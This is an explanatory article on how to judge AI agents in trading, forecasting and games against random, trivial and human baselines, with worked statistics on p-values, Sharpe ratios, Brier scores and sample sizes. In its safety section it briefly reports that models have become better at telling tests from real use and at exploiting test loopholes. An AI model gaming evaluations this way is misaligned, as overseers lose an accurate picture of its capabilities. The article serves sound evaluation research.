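# Random and trivial baselines when judging AI agents in noisy domains

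## Why can a good result in trading, forecasting or games be luck?

A baseline is the score a test would give if a coin, a fixed rule or a person took the place of the AI system. Tests of proving theorems or fixing software barely need one, because guessing would almost never succeed. In trading, forecasting and card games, a high score can be weak evidence of skill, because poor decisions often turn out well and good ones often turn out badly. Statisticians have tools for estimating how high a score chance alone can produce, and a small example with a coin is enough to explain most of them.

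### Agents and noisy domains

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can adapt as it performs complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. Many agents run on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of writing. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a language model can describe investment strategies to a person, while an agent can place the trades. The kind of trading agent tested in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gives a language model a written summary of recent prices and headlines, has it choose what to buy and sell, and passes those choices to a real or simulated broker.

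A noisy domain is one in which chance explains much of the difference between results. Coding has relatively little noise. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding tasks, the agent receives a reported problem from a real software project, and automated tests decide whether its repair works. The same repair should pass the same tests each time. Scores still vary between runs because language models choose their words partly at random, and a small early difference can lead to a different repair. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst runs. Anyone with the budget can reduce the effect of this variation by rerunning the tasks and averaging the results.

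A week of trading cannot be rerun with different news. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 5% a year, or about 0.1% a week, while luck typically moves its weekly result by 2% in either direction. It will beat the market in roughly 52 weeks out of 100, compared with 50 for an agent with no edge. We cannot tell from one good week whether an agent has an edge.

The agent's own randomness adds to the market's. Wang compared pairs of runs in which the same model traded the same period and only the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, differed. The returns within a pair differed by 5.2 points on average. The best and worst of the six models in the 2026 test period were only 8.7 points apart.

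A noisy domain can still reward skill. *Ludometrics* (2018), a paper on measuring luck in games, treats luck and skill as separate quantities: chess has much skill and little luck, slot machines have the reverse, and poker has a lot of both. Economists at Heidelberg University measured part of this using more than four million online games of chess, poker and the German card game skat. They used Elo ratings, which turn each player's wins and losses into a single number. According to the university's *Research Skat and Poker* (2020), the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely they spread, was over 170 in chess and no more than 30 in the two card games. Replacing every other chess game with a coin toss reduced the chess figure to 45, still higher than poker's.

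By the usual Elo formula, a poker player with a 30-point advantage wins about 54% of single games, which gives roughly a three-in-four chance of being ahead after 100 games. That fits the 75% that Heidelberg University reports, though its press release words the figure loosely. Skill does affect results in poker, but it takes many games to show.

### Ten questions and a coin

A forecaster who answers ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin will get eight or more right about 5.5% of the time. There are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Of these, 45 have exactly eight right answers, 10 have nine, and 1 has all ten, which makes 56 sequences with eight or more.

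The null distribution is the spread of results expected from an agent with no skill. The table shows its upper half, next to the corresponding probabilities for a forecaster whose true accuracy is 70%.

| Answers right | Sequences out of 1,024 | Chance that the coin does at least this well | Chance that a 70% forecaster does at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 62.3% | 95.3% |
| 6 | 210 | 37.7% | 85.0% |
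| 7 | 120 | 17.2% | 65.0% |
| 8 | 45 | 5.5% | 38.3% |
| 9 | 10 | 1.1% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 2.8% |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as good as the observed one. For eight right answers out of ten, it is 0.055. Reading this as a 5.5% chance that the forecaster was lucky is a common mistake, listed in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016). If 90 of 100 forecasters flip coins and the other 10 are right 70% of the time, about five of the coin flippers and four of the skilled forecasters will score eight or more. More than half of the high scorers are then lucky, even though the p-value for each is 0.055 or less.

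A p-value calculation also assumes that the guesses are independent and that nobody picked the forecaster because of the score. Someone who guesses the same way on ten questions about one election has made closer to one independent guess than ten. Survivorship bias, the error of judging from the cases that lasted without seeing the failures, breaks the second assumption.

The forecaster's measured accuracy is 80%, from eight right answers out of ten, but their true accuracy over all the questions of this kind that could be asked might be quite different. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, treats every evaluation score as a noisy estimate of true accuracy. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. For right-or-wrong answers, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula √(s(1 − s)/n),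 where s is the share right and n is the number of questions. The forecaster's standard error is therefore √(0.8 × 0.2/10) ≈ 0.126, or nearly 13 percentage points.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range of plausible values. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured average to 1.96 above it, in this case from 55% to 105%. The upper end is impossible, which shows that ten questions are too few for this shortcut. An exact calculation gives about 44% to 97%, which includes the coin's 50%. With 1,000 questions and the same 80% right, the interval would shrink to between 77.5% and 82.5%. The "95%" is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value over many studies whose assumptions all hold, as Greenland and colleagues explain.

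Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often call a result "significant" if its p-value is 0.05 or less. Eight right answers just miss that cut-off, so the forecaster needs nine. The last column of the table shows that someone who really is right 70% of the time gets nine or more only 15% of the time. That 15% is the test's power, and the other 85% of the time the test misses the skill. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that an agent has no skill, especially on a test this short.

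### The scores

Traders, forecasters and poker players measure their results differently. A trader's return is the gain divided by the starting sum, so an account that grows from $100,000 to $108,000 has returned 8,000/100,000 = 8%.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the variability of that return. The risk-free rate is the return on something like short-term government debt. If that rate is 4%, and the account's yearly returns average 8% with a standard deviation of 16%, the ratio is (8 − 4)/16 = 0.25. The economist William Sharpe describes the ratio in *Online Articles and Papers* as a "measure of return per unit of risk".

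Exposure is the part of a portfolio that rises and falls with the market or with a known investment style, such as a preference for fast-growing companies. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the exposures earned. Suppose the market returned 14% in the same year, 10 points more than cash, and the account moved half as much as the market. Its exposure earned 0.5 × 10 = 5 points above cash. The account earned 4 points above cash, so its alpha is 4 − 5 = −1 point. The agent made money, but anyone could have made more at the same exposure by keeping half their money in cash and half in an index fund that holds the whole market.

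The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap, across questions, between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Poker players measure their results in big blinds won per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, and using it as the unit makes results comparable across stakes. A player who wins $150 over 2,500 hands with a $2 big blind has won 75 big blinds, or 3 per 100 hands.

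### Random, trivial and human baselines

These numbers mean little without a random baseline, which is the range of results that an agent choosing at random under the same rules would get. In the ten-question example, the coin provides this baseline. For trading, Wang replaced the stock in each of an agent's purchases and sales with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. The results form a null distribution for picking stocks within a sector.

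A trivial baseline is a fixed strategy that needs no intelligence, such as holding an index fund or repeating the probability that a prediction market's price implies. It can be much harder to beat than random choice. For example, take two forecasters who know nothing about the events they predict. One who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25, where lower is better, while one who flips a coin and declares the answer certain averages 0.5.

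Board games show a similar gap. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) reports results for three programs without a language model, each playing ten games in three-player matches against two language-model agents. A program that chose uniformly at random among the legal moves had a mean score of 0.8%. One that rated moves by a fixed list, with some random moves mixed in, reached 10.0%. A search program that could simulate up to 1,024 continuations before each decision reached 44.6%. An agent that scored 9% in the same matches would do far better than random play but still worse than the fixed-list program. Which of these programs an agent should beat depends on what is being claimed about the agent.

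The human baseline is the measured performance of specified kinds of people on the same task under stated conditions. Amateurs who spend five minutes on a question are a weaker baseline than superforecasters, who are selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists the number of human participants, how they were recruited, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test among the details developers should report. These details are also relevant to tests in other fields.

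### Backtests, live tests and look-ahead

A backtest is a test on past events. It costs little to run and is repeatable, but it has a serious weakness called look-ahead, in which information from after the decision date reaches the agent through the data or the model's memory.

A backtest can leak future information to an agent even when the timing is off by only minutes. Wang gives the example of a headline published at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes. A backtest that matches news to prices by calendar date lets the agent trade on that headline at the 16:00 close, before it was published. On 2026 data, a simple rule that bought a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news seemed to earn 0.32% per trade this way. When the backtest held back each headline until its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the same rule lost 0.067% per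 trade.

Information a model retains from training is harder to exclude. A model trained in 2024 may already have learned how share prices moved in 2018–2020, as Li, Wang and Ma (2026) point out in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, whether individual stocks had risen or fallen over 20-day stretches of 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, while always naming the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time.

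Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, removes this problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that this leaves a short test period and therefore low statistical power. A live test, on events that have not happened yet, also rules out leaks through the data. But each trading day happens only once, so researchers cannot repeat a live test or run one on the same days with a model released later.

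### Why the question matters for safety

Developers and governments use test results to judge whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. A lucky score can raise a false alarm about an ability the system lacks, and a weak test can give false reassurance by missing an ability it has. For example, the 70% forecaster has real skill but fails the ten-question test, with its pass mark of nine, 85 times out of 100.

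Both errors can do harm. Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They also warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release, because models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests. Adding more test questions would not fix that problem. Separately, a test with low statistical power can miss a capability even when the model performs as well as it can.

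## What should an agent have to beat?

Beating random play shows far less than beating experts, and several useful baselines lie between the two. The weakest baseline picks uniformly at random among the legal actions. Beating it shows that the agent can read the situation and has some idea which actions are better, though this may take little skill in an easy game. A fairer opponent is a random player in the agent's own circumstances, with the same seat at the table or the same number of trades. Beating that player shows that the agent chose better than chance.

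The next baseline is doing nothing. A trader can stay in cash, and a designer can hand in the starting design unchanged. Trading costs money, so a random trader tends to end up behind an idle one. A trading agent that beats doing nothing has at least earned back its trading costs.

A forecaster can also do nothing, by repeating what everyone already knows. A persistence forecast predicts that the next value will be the same as the latest one. A base-rate forecast uses how often such events happened in the past. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves et al., 2010) gives the example of New York City, where it rains or snows on about 121 days a year. Someone who forecasts a 33% chance every day will be right on average but won't help anyone pick a dry day.

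If events happen with frequency p, always forecasting p gets a Brier score of p(1 − p). For the New York forecast, that score is 0.22, a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. For events that happen 5% of the time, it is 0.0475. An agent that scores 0.06 on such questions looks very accurate but does worse than always forecasting 5%.

For a trading agent, the usual trivial baseline is to buy the same assets at the start and hold them. Beating it shows that the trading increased returns, though the extra return may only be a reward for taking more risk. Another baseline is to copy a price the agent was shown. If an agent sees a prediction market at 70% and answers 70%, the traders in that market deserve the credit for its accuracy. A third is a simple rule, such as buying shares that have risen over the past year, which takes a few numbers and no judgment. An agent that can't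 beat such a rule may be doing no more than following one, at greater expense.

The toughest baselines are strong specialised programs, like the search program that did so well in the board-game matches described earlier, and people of known skill, though those people have to be good at the task. A discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias quotes a summary of a forecasting study in which experts chose the right answer 32% of the time and novices 29%. Random guessing would have averaged 28%, so an agent that equalled those experts would have shown very little skill.

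This order is only a rough guide. Doing nothing sometimes loses to random choice, and a market price usually beats a simple rule, so careful evaluators measure several baselines on the task itself.

### Matching the random baseline to the agent

UNO is a card game in which players race to get rid of their cards. Romano Martinez and Roberts (2025), in *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO*, had four language models play one-on-one games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models went second, and the player who goes first has an advantage, so a random player in the models' place would win slightly less than half the time. In 10,000 games between two random players, the second player won 48.96%.

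The best model, Mistral-Small-24B, won 52.10% of its 10,000 games, which is 3.14 percentage points above the 48.96% baseline and a clear lead with this many games. For Llama 3.1 8B, which won 50.03%, the verdict depends on the baseline. Its result looks like chance when compared with 50%, but it is 2.1 standard errors above 48.96%, with a p-value of about 0.016.

The researchers' test treats the random baseline of 48.96% as exact, but it is also an estimate, from 10,000 games, with a standard error of half a percentage point. Accounting for that error raises Llama's p-value to about 0.07, so its lead over random play is uncertain. Mistral's lead is still more than four standard errors.

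Romano Martinez and Roberts compare the three-point lead over random play with the 4.28 points gained by a program trained on UNO by trial and error. There may not be much more to gain against a random opponent, even though three points sounds small. The models were small by current standards, so the study is more useful for its method than as a measure of what AI can do in 2026.

The same researchers tested whether a language model could help another player win. They first ran three-player games with two rule-following programs and one random player, in which the programs won 36.38% and 35.00% of the time. They then replaced the random player with a language model told to help the second program. The right baseline for that program is the 35.00% it won alongside the random player. If the baseline were an equal share of 33.3%, even a helper that moved at random would seem to add 1.7 points.

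A trading agent's total profit or loss can depend heavily on how much it trades. A backtest in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) covered four prediction markets, on the Bitcoin price, the temperature in New York and American football. A random trader lost $5.13, while an agent using GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, lost $110.62. But the agent traded 2,077 contracts and the random trader only 83, so the agent lost less per contract (5.3 cents, compared with 6.2 cents). To find out whether the agent chose badly, we would need to compare it with a random trader that made the same number of trades, of the same size, in the same markets.

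The same backtest included a simple rule based on Bollinger bands, which mark prices unusually far above or below the recent average. The rule was to bet that such prices would return towards the average, and it made $66.68 on 714 contracts. Nearly all of that profit, $64.10, came from the Bitcoin market, so the rule's success depends mostly on one episode.

Exposure-matched random choice compares an agent's whole portfolio with random portfolios that have about the same exposure. The tester keeps the agent's trading dates, position sizes, holding times and share of cash, and a program replaces each asset with a random one of a similar kind. The program charges the same trading costs and repeats the process a thousand times or more. If 20 out of 1,000 random portfolios do at least as well as the agent's, the p-value is about 2%.

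A comparison with a random trader gives the agent no credit for any decision the random trader copies. If the random trader buys on the agent's dates, the comparison measures the agent's choice of assets but not its timing. To test timing, the tester would keep the assets and shuffle the dates. Wang's random swaps within a sector test the choice of assets, but they keep the agent's sectors, so an agent that had wisely moved into energy shares would get no credit for choosing that sector.

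Comparing an agent with several simple baselines can show which part of its work raised its score. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 30 language models to design a drone by setting the strength of seven parts, including the engine and antenna. Each agent could test 200 drones in up to ten batches, but could inspect the damage only on those that came back. It then submitted one design, and its score was the share of a simulated fleet of 1,000 that survived.

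| Policy | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Submit the starting design unchanged | 49.0% |
| Choose the strengths at random | 52.0% |
| Set every strength to the same high value | 52.7% |
| Run random trials, then have a language model analyse them | 57.5% |
| Best of the 30 agents | 68.0% |
| Best possible design, depending on the scenario | 78–85% |

Doing nothing was the weakest policy here. The fourth row is the most informative because it separates analysing experiments from choosing them. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the weaker agents, reached 58.7%, which is well above random choice but only about a point above the average for language models analysing unplanned trials. According to Chen and colleagues, the simple baselines overlapped the lower part of the agents' range. In the scenarios with the most misleading data, the baselines beat some of the agents.

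### Why random portfolios often beat the index

A standard benchmark can be weak. Investors usually compare a fund with a capitalisation-weighted index, which holds each company in proportion to its market value. The economist Burton Malkiel wrote that a blindfolded monkey throwing darts at the financial pages could choose shares as well as the experts. When researchers simulated choosing shares at random, the resulting portfolios did better than the index.

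In *The Surprising Alpha From Malkiel's Monkey and Upside-Down Strategies* (2013), Arnott, Hsu and colleagues drew 30 of the 1,000 largest US companies at random each year from 1964 to 2012 and put the same amount of money into each. They repeated this 100 times. In 96 of the runs, the random portfolios matched or beat the index, and on average they beat it by 1.6 percentage points a year before trading costs.

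They also tested the reverse of sensible strategies. Portfolios that favoured risky shares beat the index by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points a year, while those that favoured safe shares beat it by 2.8 to 3.8. When a strategy and its opposite both beat the index, the idea behind the strategy is unlikely to be the reason.

The explanation starts with a short formula from the same paper. For a portfolio of n stocks, where stock i has return rᵢ and weight wᵢ:

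portfolio return = average of the rᵢ + n × cov(r, w)

The covariance, cov(r, w), is positive if the stocks with larger weights had higher returns, and negative if they had lower returns. For random weights it is zero on average, so a random portfolio earns the return of the average stock. An index earns less than that whenever the biggest companies do worse than the rest.

Suppose a market has two companies. One makes up 80% of its value and returns 5%, and the other makes up 20% and returns 10%. The index earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6%, while an equal split earns 7.5%. If we swap the two returns, the index earns 9% and the equal split still earns 7.5%, so either portfolio can come out ahead without anyone showing skill.

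From 1964 to 2012, shares in small companies tended to do better than shares in large ones, as did shares that were cheap relative to measures such as accounting value. A random portfolio holds more of both than the index does. Arnott and colleagues found a tilt towards cheap companies in 99 of their 100 simulations, and the tilts towards small and cheap companies explained essentially all of the extra return. An equal-weighted portfolio of all 1,000 stocks beat the index by 1.8 points a year, but its alpha, the return left after accounting for factors such as these tilts, was only 0.15 points.

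Clare, Motson and Thomas (2013) got a similar result in *An Evaluation of Alternative Equity Indices*, using ten million random weightings of the 1,000 largest US stocks from 1968 to 2011. Nearly all of them beat the index after adjusting for risk, according to The Irish Times' *New research says any monkey can beat the experts*. For an equal-weighted portfolio, Clare and colleagues attribute 1.31 points a year to company size and 0.18 to cheapness. Both studies had commercial ties. Three of the four people on Arnott's team worked for Research Affiliates, a firm active in alternative indices, and the consultancy Aon Hewitt sponsored the study by Clare and colleagues.

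From about 1970 to 1975 and again from about 1995 to 2000, the index beat most of the alternatives that Clare and colleagues examined. But in 2016, 88% of one billion random portfolios beat the index, according to *Was 2016 really the year of the monkey* (2017) from City St George's.

More recently the result has reversed. In *Malkiel's monkeys*, Dumontier and Serfaty (2026) simulated 10,000 portfolios of 30 equally weighted stocks from the 500 largest US companies. Only 3% beat the market in 2025, and none did over the three years to the end of 2025. A few giant companies had produced most of the market's gains, but each had only a 6% chance of being in a given portfolio and would receive only a thirtieth of the money if it was.

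An agent that picks a few dozen stocks has the same problem. It could have beaten the index in 2016 without skill, and trailed it by ten percentage points in 2025 while choosing better than chance. Dumontier and Serfaty, who work for an asset management firm, propose comparing a manager with random portfolios that have the same pool of stocks, number of holdings, weighting and rebalancing. That is sensible, but the pass mark they suggest is too low. In 2025, the median random portfolio of 30 equally weighted stocks trailed the market by 11.3 points, and they would call a manager of such a portfolio skilled for doing better than that. Half of the random portfolios would pass. Finishing ahead of 95% of them would be much better evidence of skill.

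### Beating a forecast with no information

The M6 competition tested forecasting and investing together on live data, in twelve four-week rounds from March 2022 to February 2023. Each team received a list of 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). For every asset, the team gave the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the list. It also chose how much to invest in or bet against each asset (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*).

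The forecasting benchmark used no information and gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. The scoring rule is related to the Brier score but penalises a forecast more when it misses by several fifths, and lower scores are better. Exactly 20 of the 100 assets land in each fifth, apart from ties, so the benchmark scores 0.16 whatever the market does. The investing benchmark put equal amounts into all 100 assets, and the organisers ranked investment results by a version of the Sharpe ratio with the risk-free rate set to zero.

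| Result among the 163 teams present from the start | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the benchmark in forecasting | 38 | 23.3% |
| Beat the benchmark in investing | 47 | 28.8% |
| Beat both | 11 | 6.7% |

Another 25 teams submitted the 20% forecasts. The remaining 100 teams, or 61%, did worse than this no-information benchmark, partly because they were overconfident. Even among the 38 teams that beat the benchmark, outcomes they rated above 30% happened less often than they predicted. Three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all twelve rounds, but no team beat the investing benchmark in all twelve.

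Eleven teams (6.7%) beat both the forecasting and the investment benchmarks. That is the share we would expect if success at forecasting and success at investing were unrelated (0.233 × 0.288 = 6.7%). Makridakis and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between the two scores (0.04). Investing well in a short contest therefore doesn't show that an agent can forecast. The 11 teams improved on the benchmark's forecast accuracy by at most 2.2%.

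The investing benchmark is harder to interpret because it was always fully invested, while teams could hold up to 75% in cash or bet on falling prices. The benchmark lost 6.3% in the second round, when teams lost 2.8% on average, and gained 11.0% in the ninth, when teams gained an average of 2.8%. A cautious team could therefore beat the benchmark in a bad month without choosing assets well. A random investor with the same exposure as the team would have been a better test.

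Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024) report that 25% of teams beat the investing benchmark, slightly fewer than the organisers reported, and they too found skill hard to identify. The organisers say that one year is too short to separate skill from luck. The teams are also a mixed human baseline, because 39 of the 163 made one submission at the start and never updated it.

### How much better is a market than a simple rule?

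Prediction markets are among the hardest baselines to beat in forecasting, but simple rules can be almost as accurate. Goel and colleagues compared betting markets with two basic models on more than 7,000 American football games from the National Football League (NFL).

The first model used only the fact that home teams win 58% of the time. The second, the win-loss model, added each team's record over its last 16 games. It estimated the home team's chance of winning as 0.58 + (R_A − R_B)/2, where R_A and R_B are the shares of recent games that the home and away teams had won. A home team with 10 wins out of 16, playing a visitor with 6, gets 0.58 + (0.625 − 0.375)/2 = 70.5%.

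The researchers converted these probabilities into predicted winning margins and measured the typical error. They ran a similar test on the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films. The first model predicted the same average revenue for every film, and the second used the number of screens and web searches. The market was the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money.

| Typical error | One average for every case | Simple model | Market |
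|---|---|---|---|
| NFL winning margin, in game points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Film revenue, on a logarithmic scale | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The market's error was only 3% lower than the simple model's for football and 6% lower for films. In baseball, the market and the win-loss model had the same error to two decimal places over nearly 20,000 games. When Goel and colleagues added data on which teams were playing to the football market's prediction, the error stayed at 13.3, which suggests that the market price already reflected that information.

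Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* objects that a few percent of the total error can still be a large share of what anyone could have predicted. In football, learning which teams were playing and how good they were cut the error by 0.8 points, and moving from that model to the market cut it by another 0.4, half as much. Leagues also use salary caps and similar rules to keep games close, so much of the error may be unavoidable.

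Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. They repeated the comparison on the 37% of games in which a winning team met a losing one. The home-team model's error rose to 15.1, but the win-loss model's error (13.5) stayed close to those of the two betting markets (13.0 and 13.2). They also accept that small differences matter to gamblers and high-speed traders, but doubt that they would change many political or business decisions.

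The objection is stronger for football than for films. Measured by squared error, the simple football model achieves about two-thirds of the market's improvement over the home-team model. The simple film model achieves 98% of the market's improvement over a single average. We can't tell from either figure how much a perfect forecaster could have added.

Skill may improve forecasts of world events more than forecasts of sport. Astral Codex Ten estimates that professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points on mostly geopolitical questions, compared with about 0.04 for markets in the sports data. Some of that gap comes from easy questions, such as whether the US will bomb Canada next month, which a good base-rate forecast would also get right. An agent's percentage gain over a single baseline is therefore hard to interpret without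 knowing how a base-rate forecast, a simple model and the market scored on the same questions.

### Which claim needs which baseline

| Claim about the agent | Baseline it needs to beat | Why an easier comparison can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| It plays with some sense | Random legal actions from the same seat | The seat alone can create or hide a small lead |
| It picks good stocks | Random stocks with the same exposure, dates, sizes and costs | Random portfolios often beat the index |
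| It times its trades well | The same assets bought and sold on random dates | A good choice of assets can look like good timing |
| Its trading is worth the cost | Cash, and holding the same assets throughout, after all costs | In a rising market, most portfolios make money |
| It can forecast | A base-rate or persistence forecast | Always answering 50% is a poor forecast for rare events |
| It knows something the market doesn't | The price it was shown, copied at the same moment | Repeating the price earns a good score |
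| It chooses useful experiments | The same model analysing random experiments | Good analysis can make up for poor experiments |
| The task needs a language model | A simple rule using the same data | A few numbers may give most of the accuracy |
| It is a strong player | The best available specialised program | Weak opponents leave little room to show skill |
| It matches human experts | People with a measured record, under the same conditions | Some experts score close to chance |

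## How much data does it take to tell skill from luck?

A test needs more data when the agent's edge over its baseline is smaller and when luck affects each result more. Reliably detecting a small edge in a noisy domain can take thousands of questions or decades of trading.

### The sample-size rule

Suppose an agent and its baseline answer the same n questions, or trade on the same n days. The agent's measured edge is the average of the n paired differences, each being the agent's score minus the baseline's. If the differences are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of that average is σ/√n.

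The usual two-sided test at the 5% level counts an edge as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An agent whose true edge is exactly 1.96 standard errors will pass only half the time, because its measured edge is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For 80% power, the true edge has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, since a measurement falls more than 0.84 standard errors short only 20% of the time. The true edge δ therefore needs to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

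δ = 2.80 × σ/√n

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the rule (the 7.85 comes from squaring 2.80 before rounding):

n = 7.85 × σ²/δ²

Halving the edge quadruples the data needed, and so does doubling the standard deviation due to luck. Miller derives a version of this formula for language models. With invented but plausible values of 1/9 for the variance and three percentage points for the gap, the formula gives 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

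In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) used the same rule to check a public leaderboard. Of 40 comparisons between five small models, 11 had too few questions to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. One of the 11 showed a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 sentence-completion questions, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 cut-off. If the true gap were exactly 0.46 points, a second test of the same size would give a significant result only about half the time, and detecting the gap reliably would take about twice as many questions.

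### Years of trading

For a trading agent, the paired difference is its return minus the baseline's, so the risk-free rate cancels out. If S is the annual Sharpe ratio of that difference, then after T years the t-statistic (the measured edge divided by its standard error) will be about S × √T. Setting this equal to 2.80 gives T = 7.85/S².

| Annual Sharpe ratio over the baseline | Years needed for 80% power | Chance of a significant lead after one year |
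|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 7% |
| 1 | 8 | 17% |
| 2 | 2 | 52% |

The agent imagined earlier beats the market by about 0.1% a week, while luck moves its result by 2%. Its ratio is therefore 0.36, and it would need 60 years of data. A three-month live test reaches 80% power only if the agent's ratio is at least 5.6.

Recording results more often doesn't help much. A year has about 252 trading days, so each day has 1/252 of the year's edge but about 1/16 of its luck, because the standard deviation scales with the square root of time. The weaker evidence per day exactly offsets the larger number of days. Daily records give a better estimate of how much returns vary, but the average return is harder to estimate.

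Betting more often can shorten the time needed to tell skill from luck. Suppose the average gain on each bet is 0.05 times its standard deviation. The rule then requires 7.85/0.05² = 3,140 bets, which would take 63 years at 50 bets a year but less than eight months at 5,000. This works only if the bets are independent and the edge remains after trading costs. Buying 50 technology shares on the same morning is closer to making one bet than 50, because their prices tend to move together.

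Converting a monthly Sharpe ratio to an annual one can also mislead. People usually multiply by √12, which assumes that one month's return is unrelated to the next. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that this method is correct only in very special circumstances. When good months tend to follow good months, annual returns vary more than monthly returns suggest, and Lo found that the method could overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%. A fund with a reported ratio of 1.65 might have a true ratio of 1, and would need eight years of data instead of three.

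Some strategies earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a lot, as an insurer does. Their records look excellent until the first disaster. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, work out how long a track record has to be when returns have this shape. A standard approximation puts the squared standard error of a Sharpe ratio s, measured per period over n periods, at

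(1 − skewness × s + (kurtosis − 1) × s²/4)/n

Skewness is negative when large surprises are mostly losses. Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed returns and higher when extreme returns are more common. For monthly returns with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, estimating the ratio with the same precision takes about 70% more months than it would with normal returns. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list five common errors with Sharpe ratios, including wrongly assuming that returns are independent and normal, and ignoring statistical power and the minimum length of record.

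### Questions for a forecaster

Suppose a market gives an event a 60% chance, an agent gives it 45%, and the true chance is 50%. The agent is closer to the truth, and its Brier score is better by 0.0075 on average. But on any one question, its score is 0.1425 worse than the market's if the event happens and 0.1575 better if it doesn't. Luck moves the difference 0.15 from its average in either direction, which is 20 times the agent's average advantage.

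Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, prove that the variance of the difference between the agent's and the market's Brier scores is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², where q is the true probability, b is the market's forecast and p is the agent's. When q is 0.5 and the forecasts are 15 percentage points apart, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.15. Detecting a gap of 0.01 then takes 7.85 × 0.15²/0.01² ≈ 1,770 questions.

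| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7,060 |
| 0.01 | 1,770 |
| 0.02 | 440 |
| 0.05 | 70 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give a lower figure of 1,392 questions for a gap of 0.01 because they use a one-sided test. This test looks only for an agent that beats the market, and its cut-off is 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. A one-sided test is reasonable if the tester commits to it beforehand.

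They also recommend at least 140 predictions before drawing any conclusions about rankings, which seems too few. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a test of 140 questions has 80% power only for gaps of about 0.035 or more. They quote published Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public, and the test would miss that gap of 0.025 about half the time.

A simulation shows how easily a test can miss real skill. Three artificial forecasters, each given some knowledge of the true probabilities, made about 350 predictions apiece. They beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

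Past questions make larger tests feasible. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. If the standard deviation of the paired differences were again 0.15, 3,000 questions would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.008.

### Why the same questions help

Hard questions hurt almost everyone. When two forecasters answer the same questions, much of the luck in which questions came up affects both scores equally and disappears when we subtract one from the other. In symbols, the variance of the difference is

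var(A) + var(B) − 2 × cov(A, B)

and the last term is zero if A and B answer unrelated sets of questions.

Testing both forecasters on the same questions can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), expert forecasters had a mean Brier score of 0.157 on 157 questions, with a standard error of 0.0189. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 per question. If two forecasters with this much variation answered separate sets of questions, each would need about 9,000 to detect a gap of 0.01, five times the 1,770 in the paired example.

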